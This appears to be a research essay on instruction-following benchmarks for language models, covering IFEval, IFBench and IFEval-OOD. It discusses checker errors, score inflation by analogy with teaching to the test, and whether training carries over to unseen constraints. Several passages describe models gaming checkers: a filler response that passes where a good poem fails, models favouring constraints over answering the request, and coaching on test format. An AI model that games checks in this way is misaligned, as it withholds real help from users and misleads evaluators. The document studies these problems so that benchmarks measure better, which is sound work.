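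IFEval has only single-turn prompts, so it can't test whether a model keeps to an instruction from earlier in a conversation. IFBench goes a little further with a setting in which the user asks the model to rewrite its previous response to fit a constraint. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models follow constraints from real conversations over several turns, such as a demand that all responses be snarky. It also leaves out constraints that models tend to satisfy without being told, since passing those is little evidence that a model follows instructions.

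Which instructions code can check depends partly on how much work goes into writing the checkers. One WildIFEval user wanted a study plan that spread 16 courses over four semesters, with four in each and every prerequisite in the right order. A program could verify all of this, but someone would have to write it for that one request. IFEval saves work by using each checker for many prompts, which favours constraints that make sense with almost any request.

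### How far the defence of checkable constraints reaches

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present IFEval++, a benchmark built from variations on IFEval's prompts. It uses the same kinds of checker as IFEval and does not score whether a response fulfills the request. They argue that this is acceptable because a response must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt.

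If they are right, the pass rate sets an upper limit:

$$P(\text{follows the whole prompt})\le P(\text{satisfies the constraints})$$

A low score therefore counts against a model under any of the three claims, provided that the checkers are right and the user meant the constraint literally. A high score is much less informative. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval in Dong and colleagues' tests, but it may have fully followed that share of the prompts or far fewer.

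Cost and bias are good reasons to avoid using a language model as a judge when code can check the constraint. Lior and colleagues needed a language model to judge responses, but GPT-4o was too expensive at that scale, so they used open models. When people checked 20 of the first judge's verdicts, they agreed with 15. Lior and colleagues also suspect that some of the length failures were the judge's own counting errors, and they suggest that a word counter may suit such constraints better. But code can't check constraints on tone or audience, so a benchmark can avoid the judge's bias only by leaving them out. *ComplexIF* (2026) uses code to check format constraints and a language model to check instructions about meaning.

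### Counting as a source of failure

Some failures have nothing to do with misunderstanding. IFBench includes these constraints:

- alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables
- use only words whose length is a prime number
- include at least ten palindromes, each at least five characters long
- write three sentences with the same number of characters but no words in common

A model that writes nine palindromes has almost certainly understood the instruction. Most people would understand all four instructions but fail at least one without pencil and paper.

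IFEval's simpler types show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six strong models by type of constraint. On average, the models succeeded 99.1% of the time at adding a title, but only 79.7% at writing entirely in capitals and 74.2% at using a letter a certain number of times. "Use only capital letters" is probably no harder to understand than "add a title in double angular brackets".

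Dong and colleagues suggest that models may miscount letters and words because they process text as tokens. The number of tokens in a response often differs from the number of words, and a model may not have learned which tokens contain lowercase letters. They didn't test this explanation. The problem also varies a lot between models, with GPT-5 scoring 97.0% on letter counts and GPT-4.1 scoring 70.3%. Comparing the two on such constraints may therefore mostly show how well they count. Letting both use a counting program before they respond would show how much of the gap remains.

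Counting is part of claim (2), which covers checkable constraints in general. Under claim (3), counting matters only when users need exact counts, and few are likely to need words whose lengths are prime numbers.

Pyatkin and colleagues started from real requests when they developed IFBench and collected some of the constraints from users, but they kept only constraints that were easy to check with Python. They acknowledge that the results can seem contrived. One constraint requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not answer it, so a model can pass only by withholding the help that claim (3) is about.

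### Errors in IFEval's prompts and checkers

Other failures are the benchmark's fault. While building IFEval++, Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval by hand, gathered complaints from its users, and revised 49 of the 541 prompts:

| Problem | Prompts | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The checker for capitals or lowercase expects English, but the prompt doesn't mention it | 29 | Ask for English |
| The checker requires two different responses, but the prompt doesn't say "different" | 4 | Add "different" |
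| The prompt asks for at least five sections, but the checker requires exactly five | 1 | Ask for exactly five |
| The prompt allows only one language but requires words from another | 3 | Allow a few foreign words |
| The prompt contradicts the checker's settings | 5 | Rewrite the prompt to match |
| The prompt asks for six asterisks but shows seven | 1 | Show six |
| The constraints contradict each other | 6 | Remove one |

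Most of these problems are minor, since a model will usually answer an English prompt in English. The worst are in the five prompts that contradict their checkers. One asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker passes a response only if the letter appears fewer than six times, so a model can pass only by breaking the instruction. No model can satisfy the six prompts with contradictory constraints. One asks the model to repeat a request that contains commas and also to avoid commas.

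A model that followed instructions perfectly would still lose $11/541$, or about 2 percentage points, on these 11 prompts. That loss is small when models score 60%, but it is a large part of the remaining gap to 100% when they score 96%.

All the corrections in the table change the prompt, not the checker. Dong and colleagues also repaired one checker, which could count only the letters a to z and so couldn't handle a prompt that asked for four "#" characters. Changing the prompts makes the scores more consistent, but it also fits the instructions to the checker's code. For example, a person who asks for "at least five sections" is happy with six, but the corrected benchmark no longer includes that request.

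Newer benchmarks have similar faults. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an audit of 55,962 failures recorded by 30 checkers. In 503 cases, code blocks in the response had caused the checker to make a mistake. For example, a model wrote five sentences and a code block, and the checker counted eight sentences because it treated full stops inside the code as sentence endings.

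### A good poem that fails

One WildIFEval user asked for a 16-line poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted but ends up loving his family. The poem had to mention his black spots and include at least two lines of dialogue from the family. A developer could turn this into an item that code can score by counting the lines, searching for the phrase "black spots" and counting the lines with quotation marks.

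One model writes a charming 16-line poem in which the puppy has "a snowy coat with inky dots" and the family speaks twice. Another writes the phrase "black spots" on 16 lines and puts quotation marks around two of them.

| What the user wanted | Check | Poem | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 lines | count the lines | pass | pass |
| the black spots | search for "black spots" | fail | pass |
| two lines of dialogue | count lines with quotation marks | pass | pass |
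| a poem about the puppy | none | not scored | not scored |

At prompt level, the poem scores 0 and the filler scores 1. The poem could also fail the line count if it has four stanzas separated by blank lines, because a checker that includes the blank lines would count 19. Skipping blank lines would fix that, and a longer list of synonyms might catch "inky dots", but neither change would make the filler fail.

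### What a score supports before targeted training

Claim (1) is well supported. It concerns only IFEval's 25 instruction types, so the missing categories don't affect it, and the known errors are small enough to correct.

Leaving out tone and audience doesn't count against claim (2) either, because the claim covers only checkable constraints. However, users also set checkable constraints of kinds that IFEval lacks, such as writing exactly 16 lines or changing 75% of a text's words. IFBench adds 58 types, but it favours difficult ones, and its developers, like IFEval's, chose them by hand. Neither list is a random sample of checkable constraints, so a high score on IFEval makes claim (2) plausible but doesn't show which other checkable constraints it holds for.

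The support for claim (3) is indirect. Lior and colleagues compared how WildIFEval and IFEval rank models and found a Kendall's tau of 0.9. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there are no ties, the two rankings agree on 95% of pairs. IFEval's ranking of these models was therefore close to that of a test built from real requests, even though IFEval covers so little of what users ask for.

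However, WildIFEval's ranking agreed even more closely with the ranking from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at 0.96. Its agreement with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.93. IFEval may therefore have predicted success with real constraints mainly because more capable models generally do better across tests.

These rankings also include models that had already received some targeted training, so they don't cleanly show how models compare before it. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical reports for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, two of the ranked model families, as examples of targeted synthetic data for instruction following. The tests evidently still agreed after that amount of training, but the comparison predates IF-RLVR, which uses the checkers themselves as the reward.

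## Teaching to the test and score inflation

Like IFEval, school tests depend on a link between the abilities they test and those they leave out. A mathematics exam samples only some topics, and pupils who do well on them usually know the others too. In 1951, E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised tests, warned that this link would weaken wherever a test stayed in wide use, because teachers would make the tested behaviour their real objective (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). Researchers now call the result score inflation, which is the part of a score gain that exceeds the gain in the ability people take the score to represent.

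### How a gain becomes inflated

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) offers a way to separate inflated gains from meaningful ones. It treats a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning every aspect of performance that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it. An element's test weight is how sensitive the score is to it. Its inference weight is how much it matters to the target, the ability people want to know about. Messick's two threats correspond to elements with inference weight but no test weight, and elements with test weight but no inference weight.

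Let $w_i$ be the test weight of element $i$, $v_i$ its inference weight, and $\Delta_i$ the change in performance on it after preparation. If the score and the target are both weighted sums, then

$$\text{test gain}=\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\qquad \text{target gain}=\sum_i v_i\Delta_i\qquad \text{inflation}=\sum_i (w_i-v_i)\Delta_i$$

Suppose a developer trains a model on prompts like IFEval's and treats its IFEval score as a measure of how well the model acts on what users want, which is claim (3). The numbers in this example are invented.

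| Element | Test weight $w$ | Inference weight $v$ | Change | Adds to test gain | Adds to target gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | 0.4 | 0.1 | +20 | 8 | 2 |
| Format | 0.4 | 0.2 | +10 | 4 | 2 |
| Length | 0.2 | 0.2 | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Answering the request | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 13 | 2.5 |

The score rises by 13 points and the target by 2.5, so 2.5 points of the gain are real and 10.5, about four fifths, are inflation. Letter case accounts for 6 points of the inflation, format for 2 and worse answers for 2.5. Length adds none because the test weights it correctly. If the answers had stayed as good as before, inflation would still have been 8 points. To remove it entirely, the model would have had to improve by 16 points at answering requests.

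The amount of inflation depends on the claim. Someone who reads the same score as claim (1), about IFEval's own constraint types, weights each element as in the test, so $v_i=w_i$ and the inflation is zero however narrow the training was.

Scores are often not weighted sums. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) restates the framework for any scoring rule by defining an element's test weight as the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element. At IFEval's prompt level, if a model meets a prompt's three constraints independently with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the prompt passes with probability $p_1p_2p_3$, and the weight on the first constraint is $p_2p_3$. The score therefore becomes more sensitive to some constraints as the model improves at the others, and the weight on the first rises from 0.36 when the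 model meets each of the other two 60% of the time to 0.81 when it meets each 90% of the time.

Koretz and Béguin admit that inference weights are usually vague and hard to express mathematically. Nobody can therefore use the formula to calculate how inflated a real model's score is, but it does show that researchers have to measure how performance changed on the elements that the test leaves out or underweights.

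### Why predictable tests invite it

Test preparation can inflate scores only if the teacher knows something about the coming test, which often isn't hard to learn. Koretz and Béguin describe a book for the Massachusetts state test that told pupils to expect whole-number answers to Pythagorean theorem questions, and so to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises these can answer many of the exam's questions but can't find the long side of a right triangle whose short sides are 4 and 7.

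*The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) argues that the design features that make a test reliable also allow teachers to coach for it. This applies well to IFEval, because the code that lets anyone rerun the scoring also lets a developer run it millions of times during training. The list of 25 constraint types is also public, so a developer doesn't have to guess which kinds will come up.

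Scoring rules can shape teaching too. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on rubrics, the written criteria that graders use: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." IF-RLVR's design creates nearly the same situation, because its reward does not measure how well a response answers the request.

### Seven kinds of preparation

Koretz and colleagues divide test preparation into seven kinds. The table pairs each with its nearest equivalent in training a model for IFEval.

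| Kind | In a school | In training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | extra lessons | more general instruction data |
| Working harder | more effort in the same lessons | no close equivalent |
| Working more effectively | better teaching methods | a better training method on broad data |
| Reallocation | moving time to tested content | a larger share of constraint prompts in the mixture |
| Alignment | matching lessons to the standards behind the test | a wider set of constraints, such as IFTrain |
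| Coaching | drilling incidental details of the test | copying IFEval's constraint types, phrasing and number ranges |
| Cheating | showing pupils the questions | training on leaked test prompts |

Teaching more, harder or more effectively should produce real gains, at least up to a point. Reallocating teaching time can also help if the time goes to more important content, but it inflates scores when the time comes from untested content that is important to what the test is meant to measure. Pupils may really have improved on the tested topics, but it is a mistake to assume that those topics represent the whole subject.

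Coaching can make scores misleading even for a single topic, as with the memorised ratios. Similarly, if a checker counts sentences by counting full stops, a model could learn to avoid abbreviations such as "e.g." and pass more often without getting any better at limiting the number of sentences it writes.

Scores can be inflated even when a test follows the right standards. Such a test still samples a small part of its domain, so teachers under pressure have a reason to favour the sampled part. Koretz made this argument in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), where he rejected the idea that inflation isn't a problem with a "test worth teaching to". The same applies to wider constraint sets. Adding IFTrain's constraints to IFEval's gives a model practice with more of what a program can check, which should help with claim (2), but it doesn't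 increase the reward for answering the request.

The comparison with schools fails in several ways. For example, training on prompts built from IFEval's 25 instruction types is coaching if the scores are meant to support claim (3), but it is ordinary teaching of the syllabus if they are meant to support claim (1).

Schools also have a fixed number of hours, so time for one topic comes out of another, whereas a developer can add constraint prompts and keep all the other data. The model can still get worse at other tasks, because training on the new prompts changes the same parameters it uses to answer other requests. Pyatkin and colleagues' models came to put the constraints first even though nobody had removed training data on helpfulness. The make-up of the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether something like reallocation has taken place.

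Cheating normally involves breaking a rule, but a published benchmark can end up in text collected from the web by accident, with the same effect on the score.

### What happened in schools

To detect inflation, researchers usually compare gains on the high-stakes test with gains on an audit test, which covers similar content but which teachers have not prepared their pupils for. If pupils have learned the subject, their gains should carry over to different questions about it. In the United States, the usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of achievement that few teachers prepare for.

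Koretz and three colleagues published the first such study in 1991, which *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?* (Barker, 2019) recounts. When a school district replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with a similar one, third-grade mathematics scores immediately fell by half an academic year. Four years later, scores on the new test had risen to the level reached on the old test in its final year. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classrooms and found that scores on it had dropped by half a year. A general improvement in mathematics should have raised scores on both tests, so pupils seem to have mostly become better at whichever test their teachers were using.

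In the 1990s, Kentucky paid rewards to schools whose scores on its state test rose and imposed sanctions on those whose scores did not. In a survey, almost three quarters of Kentucky principals said they encouraged teachers "a great deal" to focus on content likely to be in the test. About 40% of teachers said they focused a great deal on matching their lessons to the test. Koretz and Béguin cite a 1998 study by Koretz and Barron as one of three that found very large score inflation. Kentucky is relevant to the argument about alignment because the state had built its test around its own educational standards, and Koretz counts its inflation among the most serious on record.

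On the Texas state test, the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour seemed to be closing rapidly. In 2000, Klein and colleagues compared the fourth-grade results with those from NAEP, where the gap was large and growing slightly. If both tests measured much the same thing, scores were more inflated for some groups than for others, and the state test was misleading about the groups' relative standing as well as overall progress.

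Larger comparisons also show gaps between state tests and NAEP. The figures below, from Ho and Polikoff (2025) in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary.

| Pupils | Period | Gain on state tests | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, grade 8 mathematics | 2005–2009 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 |
| 26 states | 2003–2005 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
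| Four states, mathematics | 1992–2003 | 0.09 a year | 0.05 a year |
| Four states, reading | 1992–2003 | 0.06 a year | 0.02 a year |

Ho and Polikoff warn that such gaps can have causes other than inflation. Weaker pupils might begin to skip the state test but not NAEP, or pupils might begin to try harder on the state test alone. The difference between the two gains also measures inflation well only if the audit test's weights are close to those of the target.

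Because of these problems, Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items inside the main test. A content audit item tests something relevant that the usual items leave out. A style audit item tests familiar content in an unfamiliar form. For instruction following, content audit items would be kinds of constraints the model hasn't practised, and style audit items would be reworded versions of constraints it has.

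### Phelps's objection

In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, the testing researcher Richard Phelps (2017) argues that lax test security causes score inflation and that other researchers have wrongly blamed high stakes. His main evidence comes from the 1980s, when the physician John Cannell found that every US state using nationally normed tests reported scores above the national average. With one exception, these tests had no formal consequences. But schools often administered the tests themselves and could reuse the same questions each year, so teachers could learn the questions in advance. Phelps reports no inflation in university admission tests or licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security.

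| | Tight security | Lax security |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | no inflation: SAT and ACT admission tests, licensing exams | inflation possible: some district and state exams |
| Low or no stakes | no inflation: NAEP | inflation possible: the tests Cannell studied |

Phelps also criticizes the 1991 study. The district and the tests have never been named, so nobody can repeat the study, and the district attached no formal consequences to the scores. He considers low-stakes tests unfit for auditing other tests because pupils have little reason to try. He also cites research in which pupils whose teachers spent a lot of time on test preparation scored lower than those whose teachers kept to the subject.

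Koretz and Phelps disagree partly about what makes a test "high-stakes". For Koretz, it is enough that teachers feel pressure to raise scores, with or without formal sanctions. Phelps accepts that officials in Cannell's states wanted credit for rising scores, but he doesn't call that a stake. In an earlier article, *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he objects that if press coverage is enough to make a test high-stakes, then every large public test is high-stakes and the term distinguishes nothing. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't show that pressure has no effect.

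The evidence from admission tests is also inconclusive. Phelps notes that their publishers change the questions often, which makes the tests less predictable as well as more secure. Under Koretz's theory, making tests less predictable should also reduce score inflation. Even when this year's questions are secret, teachers can work out from past papers which topics come up and drop the others. Many of Kentucky's principals told their teachers to do something much like this.

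Phelps's argument about the 1991 district is stronger. Teachers there may have come to know the old test's questions, and the pupils who retook it may not have tried hard, since the result didn't count. Familiarity with particular questions could also explain the earlier drop, but poor effort can't, because the new test was the official one then. Low effort on NAEP lowers pupils' scores, but it makes the trend misleading only if their effort changes from year to year.

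Researchers can separate the two explanations much more easily with language models. IFEval has no security because its prompts and checkers are public, so Phelps would expect inflated scores regardless of the stakes. But Yao and colleagues' agents gained more than 18 points on prompts they had never seen, which leaked prompts can't explain. Drilling on the test's format clearly works on models, whether or not it works on pupils. One of the main objections to audit tests, that pupils get bored with a test that has no consequences, also doesn't apply to models.

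### Training on the test task

Outside instruction following, researchers have measured how much preparation of this kind affects comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the training text or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. They distinguish this from training on leaked test data, which is widely considered wrong. They consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became common among athletes.

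They tested 56 base models, which are models before any training as chatbots, on two tests, the multiple-choice MMLU and the mathematics set GSM8K. They compared models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices, with the regression

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in training, $c_e$ is the amount at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, $r$, and $\epsilon$ is random error. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

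Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on each test. Older models had gained far more from the additional training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

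Deliberately training only some of the older models on the task data also produced the gap, putting those models ahead of the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups on the task data then reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Because most developers don't publish their training data, this experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison by date.

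To find out what the newer models had learned, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. In a "cloze" version, the model doesn't see a list of options, and its answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage in this format, but they had an advantage of 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options in the style of MMLU. Putting MMLU itself into cloze form reduced the newer models' advantage to 0.8 points. Newer models were better at multiple choice, but there was little sign that they knew more. In Koretz's terms, this resembles coaching on question format, and the cloze questions work like style audit items.

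The study appeared in July 2024 and covers models that are now old. A few months later, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also used task-specific training, but to forecast the scale at which a model will begin to do better than chance on a task. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most language models had no public statistics on overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders couldn't measure it without the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) surveys less obvious routes for contamination, such as paraphrased test items and training sets derived from a benchmark.

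Some developers now check for more than exact copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near duplicates and similar meaning. Unlike the Tülu 3 team's search, this one can find a paraphrased test question, but both guard against something like cheating and do not address coaching.

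Researchers could apply Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' adjustment to IFEval by giving every model the same IF-RLVR training before comparing scores. If one model's lead disappeared, it probably came from preparation for the test. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues justify the adjustment partly on the grounds that developers nearly always train base models further before releasing them. That reason doesn't apply to a finished chatbot, which people use as it is, so the score before any extra training is more relevant to them. Outsiders also often can't retrain a commercial model.

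Giving models the same preparation doesn't remove score inflation. Koretz points out that if every class's scores were inflated by the same amount, a ranking of the teachers would still be fair, but each pupil's score would be too high. Similarly, two models that had both learned to neglect the request in favour of the word limit could get the same IFEval score after the same training, and the adjusted scores wouldn't show that either had become worse at answering.

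## Whether training carries over to unseen kinds of constraint

Researchers need an audit test of constraint types the model wasn't trained on to find out whether gains on IFEval reflect claim (2), a general skill at checkable constraints. The Allen Institute for AI has built two such tests, IFEval-OOD in 2024 and IFBench in 2025. Fine-tuning on synthetic prompts with IFEval's constraint types did not improve scores on IFEval-OOD. Reinforcement learning on a wider set of constraints improved scores on IFBench substantially, although some training constraints closely resembled those in the test.

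### IFEval-OOD

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at during development. IFEval was in the development set, and its unseen counterpart was IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), which has 52 constraint types that are not in IFEval. Some of the ideas for these constraints came from other researchers, and the team wrote the rest.

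The constraint types fall into six groups. For five of them, the team combined each constraint with ten real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and annotators kept the combinations that made sense. For example, it makes little sense to require at least 23 people's names in a paraphrase of one sentence that contains no names. The sixth group consists of complete tasks written by hand, such as generating 14 rows of comma-separated data.

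| Model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.6 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 88.0 | 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 83.2 | 27.8 |

Two models from another family, Hermes 3, scored 19.4 and 24.6 on IFEval-OOD. Lambert and colleagues concluded that models "generally overfit to IFEval", meaning that the models had learned its particular constraints rather than a skill that extends to other constraints.

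The gap of more than 50 points doesn't establish that training fails to carry over to unseen kinds of constraint, because the new constraints are also harder. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Similarly, a pupil could score 85% on addition and 30% on long division without having been drilled in addition, because long division is harder.

Lambert and colleagues' training-data experiments are better evidence. The synthetic persona sets raised the fine-tuned 8B model's IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8 but barely changed its IFEval-OOD score, which was 18.0 without them and 17.6 with them. The IFEval-OOD test has no more than about 520 prompts, so each score has a standard error of at least 1.7 points. That is enough to hide a small real gain, but not one close to the 19 points gained on IFEval. Leaving out the WildChat training conversations changed the IFEval-OOD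 score by 3.2 points, which also suggests that small differences mean little.

The next training stage, preference training on a mixture that included general chat and instruction following, raised the same model's score from 17.6 to 23.9 on IFEval-OOD and from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval. IFEval-OOD could therefore detect improvement, so its difficulty does not explain why the persona data produced no gain.

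The model scored 35.6 points lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval without the persona sets, and 55.2 points lower with them. About two thirds of the gap was therefore there without the targeted data, probably because the new constraints are harder. Lambert and colleagues were right that the persona data taught IFEval's own constraints, but the effect is much smaller than the full gap.

### IFBench and the comparison of gains

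IFBench continues this work with 58 constraint types and 300 prompts. It includes all six sample constraints that Lambert and colleagues give for IFEval-OOD. The types cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formatting, copying and custom tasks. One type requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each line to be indented further than the last. Pyatkin and colleagues attached the constraints to WildChat requests held back from the public release, so that neither the request nor the constraint in a test prompt would be in a model's training data. People then checked that each request and its constraint were compatible.

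In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues took the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores as evidence that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval, the older test. However, they had deliberately chosen challenging constraints for IFBench, so the low scores could reflect overfitting or the difficulty of the new test. Comparing how much training raises scores on each test avoids much of this problem, because a test's difficulty affects scores both before and after training.

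A gain in percentage points can still mislead when one test is nearly at its ceiling. A model that starts at 81% can gain at most 19 points, while one that starts at 25% can gain 75. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the Tülu 3 8B model that had already gone through DPO, IF-RLVR produced these changes:

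| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Score after | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Gain in points | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Share of failures removed | 59% | 26% |

The model gained more points on the unfamiliar constraints, but its odds of passing a prompt rose slightly more on the familiar ones, by a factor of 2.8 on IFEval compared with 2.4 on IFBench. These gains differ by 0.16 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.26 if one treats the four scores as independent samples, so the difference may be chance. Training also removed a much larger share of the failures on the familiar constraints. No scale is obviously the correct one, so these numbers can't give an exact rate of carry-over.

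But the gain on IFBench is substantial on every scale. The earlier training on persona data, by contrast, raised log-odds by 0.84 on IFEval and lowered them by 0.03 on IFEval-OOD. IF-RLVR uses both a different method and different constraints, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of them explains the difference in results.

### How unfamiliar the test constraints were

Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to teach skills that IFBench also tests. They describe the training and test constraints as separate, but the two lists contain several close relatives and one near-duplicate:

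| Training constraint in IFTrain | Test constraint in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Copy a span of the prompt, located by character | Copy a span of the prompt, located by word |
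| Start and end the response with the same word | Start and end each paragraph with the same word |
| Use no word twice | Use no word more than a set number of times |

Someone who can include ten palindromes after learning to include one has extended the skill only a little. A gain on IFBench is therefore partly evidence that training carries over to similar constraints, which supports a narrower conclusion than claim (2).

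The results by group help to separate near from far:

| IFBench group | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| Sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 |
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 |

The words group improved most, and it contains four of the six test constraints in the table of relatives. The format group has few close relatives in IFTrain. Its constraints include ending every sentence with an emoji, nesting brackets five levels deep and capitalizing every major word. Some others require bullet points, as IFEval does, but the format group's 29-point gain is still the best sign in these results that training helped with constraints unlike those it included.

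Counting improved least, even though several IFTrain constraints involve it. Each group contains only a few dozen prompts, so a gain of 7.8 points could be due to chance. Results for individual constraints, sorted by their similarity to the training constraints, would better show how far the skill carries over to unseen constraints.

### What changes the amount of carry-over

In one series of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's constraint types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were added. Part of what a model gains from practising IFEval's types is therefore specific to those types. Across the experiments, models trained on a larger and more varied set of constraints also did better on unseen ones, as one would expect if several separate skills each need practice.

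Another series of experiments left one category of IFEval's constraints out of training at a time. Removing the length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Removing letter case or detectable format made little difference, with the model still scoring 89.65. The starting model already satisfied 94.2% of the format constraints and had little left to learn, so this result doesn't establish that skill at format carries over from other constraints. The starting model satisfied only 68.6% of the length constraints, and training on other types evidently didn't make up for the missing practice on length.

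Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results on both IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though test prompts have at most three constraints in IFEval and two in IFBench. Longer lists may help because they teach a model to handle several requirements at once, or because they give it more checked constraints to learn from in each response. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

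The IFBench scores from the team's comparison of GRPO with DPO give a less encouraging picture of carry-over than the headline result:

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | none | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned only | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuned only | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | none | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
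| Fine-tuned, then DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 points on IFBench, where the standard error of each score is about 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO was therefore mostly on constraint types from the training set. Starting from the DPO-trained model, GRPO added 0.70 in log-odds on IFEval and 0.25 on IFBench. The headline run used the same starting model and algorithm but gained 0.86 on IFBench.

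The smaller gain may be related to the amount of data, since this comparison used 31,751 prompts and most of the team's experiments used 60,000 to 100,000. Whatever the reason, carry-over varied several-fold between two versions of nearly the same recipe, so the headline figure is not a reliable estimate of what another developer's training would achieve.

Training also carried over unevenly between single prompts and conversations. A Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained only on single-turn prompts scored 71.7 on IFBench's multi-turn rewriting prompts, higher than the 68.6 of a version trained only on such conversations. On single-turn prompts, the conversation-trained version scored only 34.7, compared with 45.9 for the single-turn version and 31.3 before training. Training on a mixture gave the best IFBench scores in both settings, 54.8 on single-turn prompts and 72.9 on multi-turn prompts.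 Perhaps the model learns less from rewriting because it already has an answer and only needs to make it fit the constraint.

### Reasoning before the response

Pyatkin and colleagues obtained their highest single-turn IFBench scores from base models. Tülu 3 8B is itself built on Llama 3.1 8B, so these two runs start from the same pretrained model:

| Starting point for IF-RLVR | IFEval after | IFBench after |
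|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base model | 88.2 | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The model with the lower IFEval score did almost 10 points better on unfamiliar constraints. Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 showed the same reversal, though OLMo 2's difference on IFBench was only 2 points. The base models also trained with a template that told them to reason before answering, and they could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. These differences could explain the reversal, so it isn't clear evidence that earlier chatbot training gets in the way of a general skill.

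Reasoning alone can have a very large effect. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super with its reasoning mode off and on:

| Nemotron 3 Super | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 79.85 | 37.4 |
| Reasoning on | 90.20 | 69.7 |

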